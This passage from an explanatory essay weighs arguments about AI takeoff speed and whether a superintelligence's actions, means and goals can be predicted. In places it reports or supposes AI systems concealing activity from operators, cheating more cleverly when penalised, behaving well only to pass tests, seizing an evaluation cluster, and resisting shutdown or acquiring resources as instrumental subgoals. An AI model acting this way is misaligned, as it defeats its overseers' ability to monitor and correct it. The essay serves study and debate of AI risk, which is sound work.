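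Yudkowsky also argues that a precursor can contain nearly all the ideas in an invention and have almost none of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had a currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design, but they haven't got 10 percent of the way to the Moon.

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument that evolution was not selecting apes for skill with technology, and that features nobody is selecting for can change very abruptly, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful the whole time. Yudkowsky answered that this explains the jump in evolution but doesn't show that AI will avoid one. He argued that since a modest number of genes turned an ape into a creature that could eventually build nuclear reactors, there must be small changes to a mind that make it far more general. He seems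 right that such changes exist. It is less clear that AI developers will come across one as suddenly, because they are looking for generality and will use weak forms of it when they find them.

Even a strong precursor may have little visible effect. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed far longer to get permission to use it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He expected economic growth to stay on trend until the world ended. A precursor may also have a reason to hide. An AI that can conceal 95 percent of its activity might wait until it could conceal everything, because its operators would probably catch it if it acted sooner.

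He gave his shortest estimate of the interval when he discussed self-improvement. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. By analogy, he suggested, AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month before AI that is great at it, or possibly an hour. He offers no calculation to get from 10,000 years to an hour, and the estimate has not held up for language models. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026, and METR found progress there about twice as fast as before. AI has therefore been mediocre at improving itself for months without becoming great at it. So far, this fits Christiano's 2021 view better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually before the end of the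 world, while Yudkowsky thought that AI doing all the research sounded like something that would come afterward.

That does not rule out a sudden jump somewhere else. Yudkowsky expects the dangerous system to be an odd prototype on the edge of a busy field, as the first nuclear pile was in military research. A system built on Byrnes's missing algorithm would be such a prototype. Today's language models would not be its precursors in any useful sense, and its own weaker versions might not exist for long.

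Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet that would settle the matter and failed, partly because Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions come true only at the very end. They came closest with Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky was tempted to bet on "literally anything else but that". Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding agent alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano's forecast was much too low, but coding assistants did improve over several years while anyone could buy them.

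### Four hours of chess

People who expect a fast takeoff often cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind described in December 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and no human games. It started by playing random moves against itself, and after about four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. After nine hours of training, it played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72.

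In this case a machine did cross the whole human range in an afternoon, but chess is unusually well suited to that. The rules determine who won, so every game gave perfect feedback, and AlphaZero could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. DeepMind also used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games, so those four hours amount to more than two years of work for a single chip. AlphaZero didn't improve its own design, either. People wrote the learning method, which stayed the same throughout, and getting better at chess didn't give AlphaZero the ability to improve it.

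AlphaZero went from hopeless to superhuman at chess in hours, but it was only a modest step beyond the best existing chess program, because computers had been beating world champions for years. Its score of 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. Critics added that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish.

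Christiano thought that Yudkowsky greatly overestimated how far AlphaZero broke the trend. He attributed AlphaGo's earlier leap in Go to a large laboratory, DeepMind, entering a field where individual programmers had set the records, and he thought even that leap amounted to only a few years of progress. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a similar leap is less likely in general AI, where several large companies already spend enormous sums. Yudkowsky worried instead that someone might connect AlphaZero's kind of rapid learning to an early general AI, which could then master any field where reliable feedback is easy to get about as quickly as AlphaZero mastered chess.

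### From 5 to 98 percent in 14 months

Mathematics is a better test than chess, because it takes a much wider range of skills and AI was poor at its hardest problems until recently. When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no other AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it is no longer much use for telling the best models apart.

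That is abrupt by most standards, but some of the abruptness comes from how tests work. If all the problems are about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for a long time and then solve nearly all of them in a short period. The ratio of solved to unsolved problems is a more even measure. It rose from 1:19 to about 41:1 in 14 months, which is between nine and ten doublings, or about one every six weeks. This is only approximate because the problems were revised.

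*Superintelligence FAQ* puts invented numbers on Bostrom's comparison of the village idiot and Einstein, with rats at 30, the idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. A machine that gained two points a year would take 30 years to get from rat to idiot and five more to reach Einstein. Anyone who waited for human-level AI before preparing would have missed most of the available time, even though progress never sped up.

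Fourteen months is still more than 400 times as long as a day, and the scores were public. Progress was faster in October 2026, when AI produced a surge of mathematical results. Christiano considered the surge greater than the advances of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He called it an alarming "warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He thinks the two fields are very similar, although machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power.

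The comparison supports the idea that a takeoff could surprise most people, but not that it would come without precursors. Mathematicians who had followed the scores for a year had good reason to expect something like what happened in October, even if they couldn't have predicted the month.

### Smooth inside, sudden outside

These arguments about warning don't establish who would get it. Suppose a company improves its best model by 20 percent a month and releases a new version every six months. Its staff see steady progress, while everyone else sees a threefold jump twice a year. If the company waited 18 months to release the next version, outsiders would see a jump of nearly 27-fold, even though progress inside the company had stayed steady.

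In one small historical example, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015, but the public did not hear about it until late January 2016.

The gap between companies' internal and released models now matters more. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control, and many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest ones. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models internal.

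If companies kept their strongest models internal, Christiano's argument would still hold inside those companies, where weaker models would come before stronger ones. But he expected the rest of the world to see the change coming through products, profits and faster economic growth, and an unreleased model produces much less of all three. It can still speed up the company's own AI research. The company could therefore go through a takeoff that was gradual from the inside, while everyone else learned of it near the end.

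Evidence from inside an AI company has already changed forecasts. After METR published its report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that benchmarks and other observations have since shown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought a large part of this change in forecasts should have come months earlier and asked why people had needed METR to believe what the companies were saying. The criticism is fair, but AI companies benefit from looking successful, so it was also reasonable to want an independent check.

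A gradual takeoff could give another kind of warning. As *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* explains, many of the ways in which a superintelligence might ignore its makers' intentions would show up first in weaker systems that can't take over the world. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand. Some of these early problems have already appeared. For example, in an incident known as the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took control of the computer cluster running their evaluation.

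Such warnings may become harder to interpret as systems improve. According to the introduction to the lectures in which Christiano discusses the incident, when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Fewer detected cases could therefore mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides more of its cheating, which is a mild form of what Yudkowsky feared.

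### Christiano's timescale in 2026

Christiano gave those talks, the Hinton Lectures, in Toronto in November 2026. He began by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He thought there was meaningful risk even in the next 6 to 12 months, though much of the risk lay further out. BetaKit quotes him as saying 6 to 18 months in the second lecture. He put the chance of a takeover at about even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that all such numbers are subjective opinions.

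Those figures are estimates of when people might lose control, and a takeover could follow either a slow or a fast takeoff. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of a takeover in the same period nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his most obvious mistake as a forecaster has been to expect much slower progress. Over the previous two months, he had changed his mind further because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. He now sees very little chance of a transition that looks smooth.

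His dates have changed much more than his account of how AI progress would speed up. He still expects AI to take over more and more of AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next, much as he told Yudkowsky in 2021. According to thezvi's summary, he thinks this could bring ten years of AI progress in one year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute would take about six months. These forecasts don't require a system to go from human level to superintelligence overnight.

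In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion might come. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

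Christiano's new dates are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as he once defined it, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, or 13 percent over four years. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and transformed the economy soon afterwards, the four-year doubling would not have time to happen first, so the takeoff would be fast by his definition. Bostrom would still call it moderate if AI took months to go from human level to superintelligence.

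## Why do proponents say a superintelligence cannot be predicted?

Whether a takeoff lasts a day or a year, people end up sharing the world with a system far more intelligent than they are. Many writers conclude that nobody could predict what it would do. They may mean any of four things, and a beginner's game of chess against a grandmaster helps to tell them apart:

- The system's particular actions: the beginner can't predict the grandmaster's next move.
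- The means it discovers: the beginner may lose to a kind of attack they never knew existed.
- Its goals: the beginner assumes that the grandmaster wants to win, which is probably right.
- The final outcome: the beginner can be almost certain of losing.

Most arguments for unpredictability are about actions, while most of the reasons for fear are about goals.

### A story nobody could write

Vinge ran into the problem as a fiction writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, but he never wrote the important sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his account of trying something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

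An author can say that a character is a genius, but still has to invent what the genius says. The author can partly get around this by spending a week on a reply that the character gives immediately.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge applied the lesson to forecasting in general. Once superhuman minds exist, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded". He also wrote that the point past which science fiction writers could not foresee the future had moved closer. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now even an interplanetary civilisation seemed to lie beyond that point.

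These writers' trouble is only modest evidence about forecasting, because a forecaster may only need to know whether people survive, not the scenes and dialogue a novelist needs. Vinge later put the point more mildly. In *Singularity*, a message to critics, Vinge (1998) claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that he liked to speculate about the world that would follow, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. By 2005 he was calling that world "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which allows that some things about it could be known.

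In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work, Yudkowsky separated a modest version of Vinge's view from an extreme one. In the modest version, minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In the extreme version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable once such minds appear, because only someone equally smart could know what they would do.

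Yudkowsky remarked that the extreme version of the unpredictability claim, that nothing can be known about minds smarter than our own, tends to contradict the extreme version of the intelligence explosion. Someone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to keep improving itself until it is vastly superhuman is predicting what a mind smarter than their own will do. If the extreme claim were true, nobody could know that the AI would keep improving itself.

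### Whoever could predict the moves could play them

The argument behind the extreme version is about chess, and it has four steps:

1. Suppose that you could predict, in any position, exactly where a stronger player would move.
2. You could then make those moves yourself whenever you faced the same positions.
3. You would therefore play as well as the stronger player.
4. You don't play that well, so you can't predict all of the stronger player's moves.

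Arbital gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have used their own chess skill to predict its moves, because none of them could have beaten Kasparov. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up knowing which moves it would make, though they still knew it would try to win.

In his 2008 blog post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers what we can still predict. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in the same position. Yet he believes Kasparov is better, which gives him a testable prediction that Kasparov will probably win. He can make this prediction without being able to predict any of the moves.

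As we come to think that an agent is more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. On this view, we can still know something about minds smarter than ours.

The uncertainty also differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose that on each turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for any given turn are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

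If you always give one move an 80 percent chance of being played, and your estimates are accurate, each opponent will surprise you about eight times in a 40-move game. RandomBlue's surprises are accidents and most will be mistakes, while Deep Blue's are moves it rated above the one you thought best, so each should make you more pessimistic about your chances. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to some professional commentators, but AlphaGo won the game.

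We can't tell who will win just from being unable to predict an opponent's moves. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, and that the more bizarre their moves, the surer you become of beating them. We predict the result from what the opponent wants and how good they are at getting it.

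An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it even when no superior mind is involved. Yudkowsky's second example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure that they will arrive. The friend isn't cleverer than he is but knows the streets. A commenter offered the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. Some of a superintelligence's behaviour would be unpredictable for the same reason, because it would react to events that nobody could foresee.

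### What if the predictor has a computer?

The chess argument works only if the person predicting must rely on their own skill alone and keep up with the game. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the condition "without machine aid", and a commenter there asks whether someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute turn. A person who checked one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 68,000 years to predict one move.

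Deep Blue has become easier to predict since 1997, though it hasn't changed, because computers are faster and chess engines are better. Anyone with its program and enough computing power could find out its next move before it played, even if they were a poor chess player. Without the program, a modern chess engine could still guess many of the moves, since today's engines play much better on much less hardware.

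Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating at chess, uses the same advantage to predict human players. His model, which he describes in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), gives a probability to every possible move on each turn. Its only inputs are the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill. With such a model, a club player can make respectable predictions about a world champion, though only as probabilities. When Regan expanded the model, it fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply than before, but it also gave almost no chance to some moves that people had played.

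If a superintelligence were the most capable system in existence, people would have no stronger machine to consult, but they might have a copy of it. A program that receives the same inputs and makes the same random choices will produce the same outputs, so a copy running in isolation could reveal what the original was about to do. This is easy in chess because the position on the board contains everything the program needs. An AI that deals with people, markets and other computers receives inputs that depend partly on its own earlier actions, and its operators would have to guess or simulate those inputs. They would also need to run the copy ahead of the original, either by slowing the original down or by giving the copy faster hardware.

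Very simple games are another exception, though it would be hard to find a real situation as closed. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. In draughts, or checkers, computer scientists proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so someone with access to their solution can avoid losing to any opponent, however intelligent.

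### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a general proof. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. The proof supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence and derives a contradiction from three premises:

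1. Anyone who can predict these decisions can make the same decisions.
2. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

As evidence, he points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and AlphaZero did not know what their programs would do on each turn. He repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

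The second premise is the weak one. Someone who reads out a chess engine's moves makes the same decisions as the engine, but nobody would call them a great chess player. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that the person and the engine together are as good as the engine. But the proof would then need a stronger third premise, that a superintelligence is smarter than any person with any tools, including a copy of the superintelligence, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee this.

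Even if all three premises are true, the proof shows only that a person can't predict every decision a superintelligence makes. It is compatible with someone predicting 999 decisions out of 1,000, although the one they miss could be the most important. Yampolskiy accepts that the proof doesn't rule out partial prediction, and says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He thinks the limit is most severe for a superintelligence in unfamiliar territory, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the proof.

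He also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but this can't be right everywhere. If a player leaves a queen unprotected, a grandmaster will take it more reliably than a beginner, so the grandmaster's move is easier to predict. Regan uses a similar point to catch cheats. He explains in the slides *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that matching the computer's choice is weak evidence of cheating when one move is obviously best, but much stronger evidence when many moves are about equally good. Intelligence makes an agent harder to predict mainly when we can't see the best choice ourselves.

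The proof also can't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability means a 100 percent safe AI can never be built. Programmers can make sure that a chess program's next move will be legal, even though nobody can predict which move it will choose. Safety similarly requires knowing that every action an AI might take is acceptable, which people could know without predicting the action it will take. A better argument for his conclusion would be that nobody can list all the actions possible outside a game.

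### Means that nobody thought of

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable for us when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say with any precision what it can and can't do. A powerful chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play. The novice can easily contain it in the wider world, since it won't reach out and knock the board over.

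Yudkowsky fears an AI that is uncontainable in the real world. In what he calls the strong form, the AI knows facts that we don't and uses them in plans that we would not recognise as workable even if we saw them beforehand. This goes further than the chess argument, because a beginner who loses to an unfamiliar attack still knows all the rules and can usually follow the winning moves afterwards.

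Yampolskiy's paper reproduces two arguments for the strong form of the claim. The first is that some domains are rich and poorly understood, such as human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although their brains were the same, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the rules.

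The historical argument gives a reason to expect surprises in general, but it doesn't show how large they would be or how soon they would come. The twentieth century's advantage came from centuries of experiments and accumulated tools as well as from thought, and a day-old system would have had little time to run experiments of its own.

Yampolskiy quotes the observation that an AI less competent than a human overall could still be unpredictable if it searched among possibilities that humans find hard to explore. He also cites surveys with many examples of unexpected behaviour by simple programs, including programs that evolve their solutions by trial and error.

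A superintelligence with a known, harmless goal could still cause harm through means we didn't foresee. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explainer, warns that we would be unable to predict the harmful side effects of a superintelligence's actions. Yudkowsky's passenger can be certain of reaching the airport without knowing whether the driver will jump red lights on the way. Knowing a goal lets us predict only the part of the outcome that the goal is about, and the rest depends on how the goal is achieved.

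### Can any procedure tell whether a program will do harm?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) makes a different kind of argument, about the outcome itself. It starts from a theorem about computer programs. Some programs eventually halt, while others run for ever. Determining which will happen is called the halting problem, and in the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve it for every program and input.

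The proof starts by assuming that a checking program could always tell whether other programs halt. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, halting if the prediction is that it will run for ever, and running for ever otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same trick works on people. In a short essay for Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), the mathematician and writer Rudy Rucker observes that if you could predict your own actions, you could deliberately do something else.

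Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm in a few steps:

1. Take any program, with any input.
2. Write a new program that first runs the old one in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody. If the old program halts, the new one then does something that harms people.
3. The new program does harm if the old one halts, and otherwise it does none.
4. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will do harm could therefore always tell whether a program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

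To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program a computer can run, receive any input, and do at least one thing that harms people. They conclude that no procedure can be guaranteed to stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

The mathematics is sound, but the result applies only to a checker that has to be right about every possible program. People can still build a checker that is right about some programs and answers "don't know" about the rest, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) acknowledges for the halting problem. Operators who run only the programs that such a checker proves safe will reject many harmless ones, but they won't run a harmful one by mistake. Engineers do roughly this when they write train control software in a restricted style so that they can prove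 it correct.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this can't work for a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They say people would want it that way so that it could help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. Programmers have proved important properties of compilers and small operating systems written in general-purpose languages, so the language is not really the obstacle. The rest of the reply is strong, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to humans, and today's leading models are enormous networks of numbers produced by training, which no programmer designed to be easy to analyse. These obstacles are practical, though, and would be just as serious if Turing's theorem were false.

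The theorem also depends on unlimited time. In principle, someone can always find out whether a program will do harm within its first trillion steps on a known input by running it in isolation for that many steps. A superintelligence's first day is also finite, so the same test would work in principle. But as with the copy of the chess program, the answer may come too late, and nobody knows the inputs.

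Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such questions are in practice. These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt, given a fixed number of internal states. The best five-state program known, found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When the paper first appeared, people believed that about 40 other five-state programs ran forever, but nobody had proved it.

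In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case, using methods that worked for particular families of programs rather than a general procedure. So a theorem about all programs doesn't necessarily stop people from understanding the ones they care about. But these programs were small enough to write on a postcard, and the proof still came 35 years after the discovery of the record-holder.

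Alfonseca and colleagues also suggest that we might not know when a superintelligence had arrived. They cite Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. But the same theorem rules out a procedure that decides, for every program, whether it ever makes a legal chess move, and people still rate chess programs by having them play games. People will likewise judge whether a system is superintelligent by testing it.

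These limits also apply to things other than intelligent machines. Rucker applies the same reasoning to tornadoes and slot machines, and argues that most processes have no shortcut for predicting their results. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people open apps all day without worrying. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt seems right, but the reason is that a superintelligence might be extremely capable and have harmful goals, which is unrelated to the halting problem.

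### What would it want?

None of these arguments shows that a superintelligence's goals are unknowable. The chess argument even depends on knowing the goal. Kasparov's win is predictable because the rules define winning and everyone knows he wants to win. The case for worrying about goals is separate and has two parts.

The first part is that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, searched through possible continuations and chose the moves that led to the highest-scoring positions. If its programmers had reversed the scores, the same search would have been just as good at finding the quickest way to lose.

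A superintelligence might understand what is good without wanting to do it, much as a successful fraudster understands what honest people value and uses that understanding to rob them. Some people object that a truly intelligent mind would discover what is good and want to do it, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can recognise a moral truth without being moved by it. The objection is reassuring only if it holds for every possible superintelligence, and nobody has shown that it does.

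The orthogonality thesis doesn't by itself make an AI's goals unpredictable. A thermostat can be set to many temperatures, but its setting isn't mysterious, because someone chose it. If developers could choose an AI's goals as reliably, those goals would be the easiest thing about it to predict.

The second part of the case is that they can't yet do this. One problem is that they may ask for the wrong thing. Alfonseca and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of a superintelligence told to maximise happiness in the world. It pursues exactly that goal and decides that the most efficient way is to destroy all life on Earth and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

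Training may also produce a different goal from the one the developers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the AI became very good at the game. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the AI still jumped skilfully over every obstacle, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

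During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had led to the same behaviour and earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured the goal that the researchers intended. The AI kept its skill on the new levels but didn't pursue the intended goal. This was a small system, and the researchers could easily have corrected the fault by moving the coin about during training, but only if they had thought of the difference between the goals beforehand or noticed it in a test. Developers of a superintelligence would have to tell apart goals that lead to the same behaviour while people are in control but to very different behaviour afterwards, and they can't safely run a test in which people have lost control. A system that recognised a test might also behave well just to pass it.

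That makes a system's goals hard to verify, but not unknowable. *Event horizon thesis*, a short LessWrong entry on Vinge's view, explains that someone who can predict a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them. But if we are unsure of its goals, greater ability makes us less sure of the outcome, because a powerful system with strange aims could reshape the world to fit them, while a weak one would leave it much as it was.

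A very fast takeoff would add another difficulty. An AI that designs a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, as Deep Blue's programmers did. If a takeoff took 24 hourly rounds of redesign, and each had a 99 percent chance of preserving the system's goals, the goals would have about a 79 percent chance of surviving all 24. With 1,440 one-minute rounds and the same 99 percent chance in each, that would fall to less than one in a million.

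The real chance might be much better than that. A system has a strong reason to preserve its goals, since a successor with different goals would not pursue them, and it should get better at checking its successors as it improves. Its goals would then be most likely to change in the early rounds, when it was still about as intelligent as the people who built it and no better than they were at predicting the goals of a smarter system.

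## What can still be predicted about a mind smarter than ours?

Some people who call a superintelligence unpredictable also predict that it would kill everyone. This looks like a contradiction, because if nobody can know what such a system would do, nobody can know that it would be dangerous. Bostrom's argument, as Benthall summarises it, also combines the two ideas, since the threat comes from a predictably rapid takeoff and unpredictable goals.

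The usual answer is that ends can be easier to predict than means, an idea called Vingean uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give this answer in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) to critics who think nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would do.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares based their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the distinction between hard calls, which are predictions of the details, and easy calls, which are predictions of where the details will lead. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes their two main examples. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly not win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be after ten minutes in hot water, but the ice will melt.

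They think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. Their book includes a long story about an AI takeover, but they explain in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that it isn't a prediction. Each step in such a story may be plausible, but the whole story soon becomes unlikely as steps are added. If ten steps each have an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent. They still expect other versions of the story to end in an AI takeover.

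The lottery and the ice cube are easy to predict because people know the odds. A lottery in which you choose six numbers out of 49 has about 14 million possible tickets, and the draw doesn't depend on your reasons for choosing your numbers. Physicists know that nearly all arrangements of the molecules lead to melted ice. Nobody has a comparable count of the goals training might give an AI, or of how many would leave people alive.

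Quirk accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed ours and could defeat us, but is less convinced that they would choose to, or that they would fail to serve the people who made them. Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of an easy prediction that turned out wrong, the flight attendant Vesna Vulović, who survived after her plane broke up in the air in 1972.

Even the means may be less mysterious than the comparison with chess suggests. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that experts can explain most of AlphaZero's moves, and can often understand the rest after playing out a few variations. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. However, Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, and understanding a move after it has been played is easier than predicting it.

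### Three grounds for prediction

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives three grounds on which people might predict what a superintelligence would want:

- **Design.** If its designers know how to build a system that stably pursues the goal they choose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. We might even predict this before they build it, from knowing who they are and what they want.
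- **Inheritance.** A system that someone made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.
- **Common subgoals.** Some things are useful for almost any goal, so we can expect a superintelligence to seek them even if we know almost nothing about what it ultimately wants.

The first ground is weak at present. Yudkowsky and Soares describe today's AI as grown rather than crafted. During training, a program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of a model's hundreds of billions of internal numbers would have made the right output more likely, then adjusts each number accordingly. Engineers choose which outputs count as right, but they don't design what develops inside the model to produce them.

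Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's preferences to the human taste for ice cream. Evolution shaped our appetites in a world without ice cream, and aliens studying our ancestors would have struggled to predict that we would prefer it to anything those ancestors ate. An AI that became able to invent new options might likewise prefer something that never came up in training. Quirk mostly accepts this, but doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that an AI would be creative enough to find such options.

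The second ground doesn't apply directly, since nobody has copied a human brain. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which might count as a weaker form of inheritance. They learn a great deal about human motives this way, but a system can know about a motive without having it. Any motives a model did acquire might not survive many rounds of redesign.

Only the third ground for prediction works without any knowledge of the system's goals, and most confident forecasts of danger depend on it. Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its goals.

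### What almost any goal requires

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro was the first to set this idea out at length, in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He says systems will try to understand and improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His first example is a chess-playing robot, which he expects to resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its makers take special precautions.

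Bostrom prefers not to call these drives, because the word suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of things they care about. He calls the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. He lists five of these, with exceptions:

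| Subgoal | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | A system that still exists can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping its present goals | With different goals, it would stop working towards these | Adopting a new goal might persuade others to trust it |
| Becoming more intelligent | It would make better decisions | Reliable advice might be cheaper |
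| Improving technology | It could get more from the same materials | Development might cost more than it brings in |
| Acquiring resources | Most projects can use more energy, matter and computing power | Competitors might already hold them |

His example of an exception to the third subgoal is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

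Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into mathematics. They divide the universe into n regions and give the agent a score for the final state of each one, so that its total utility is

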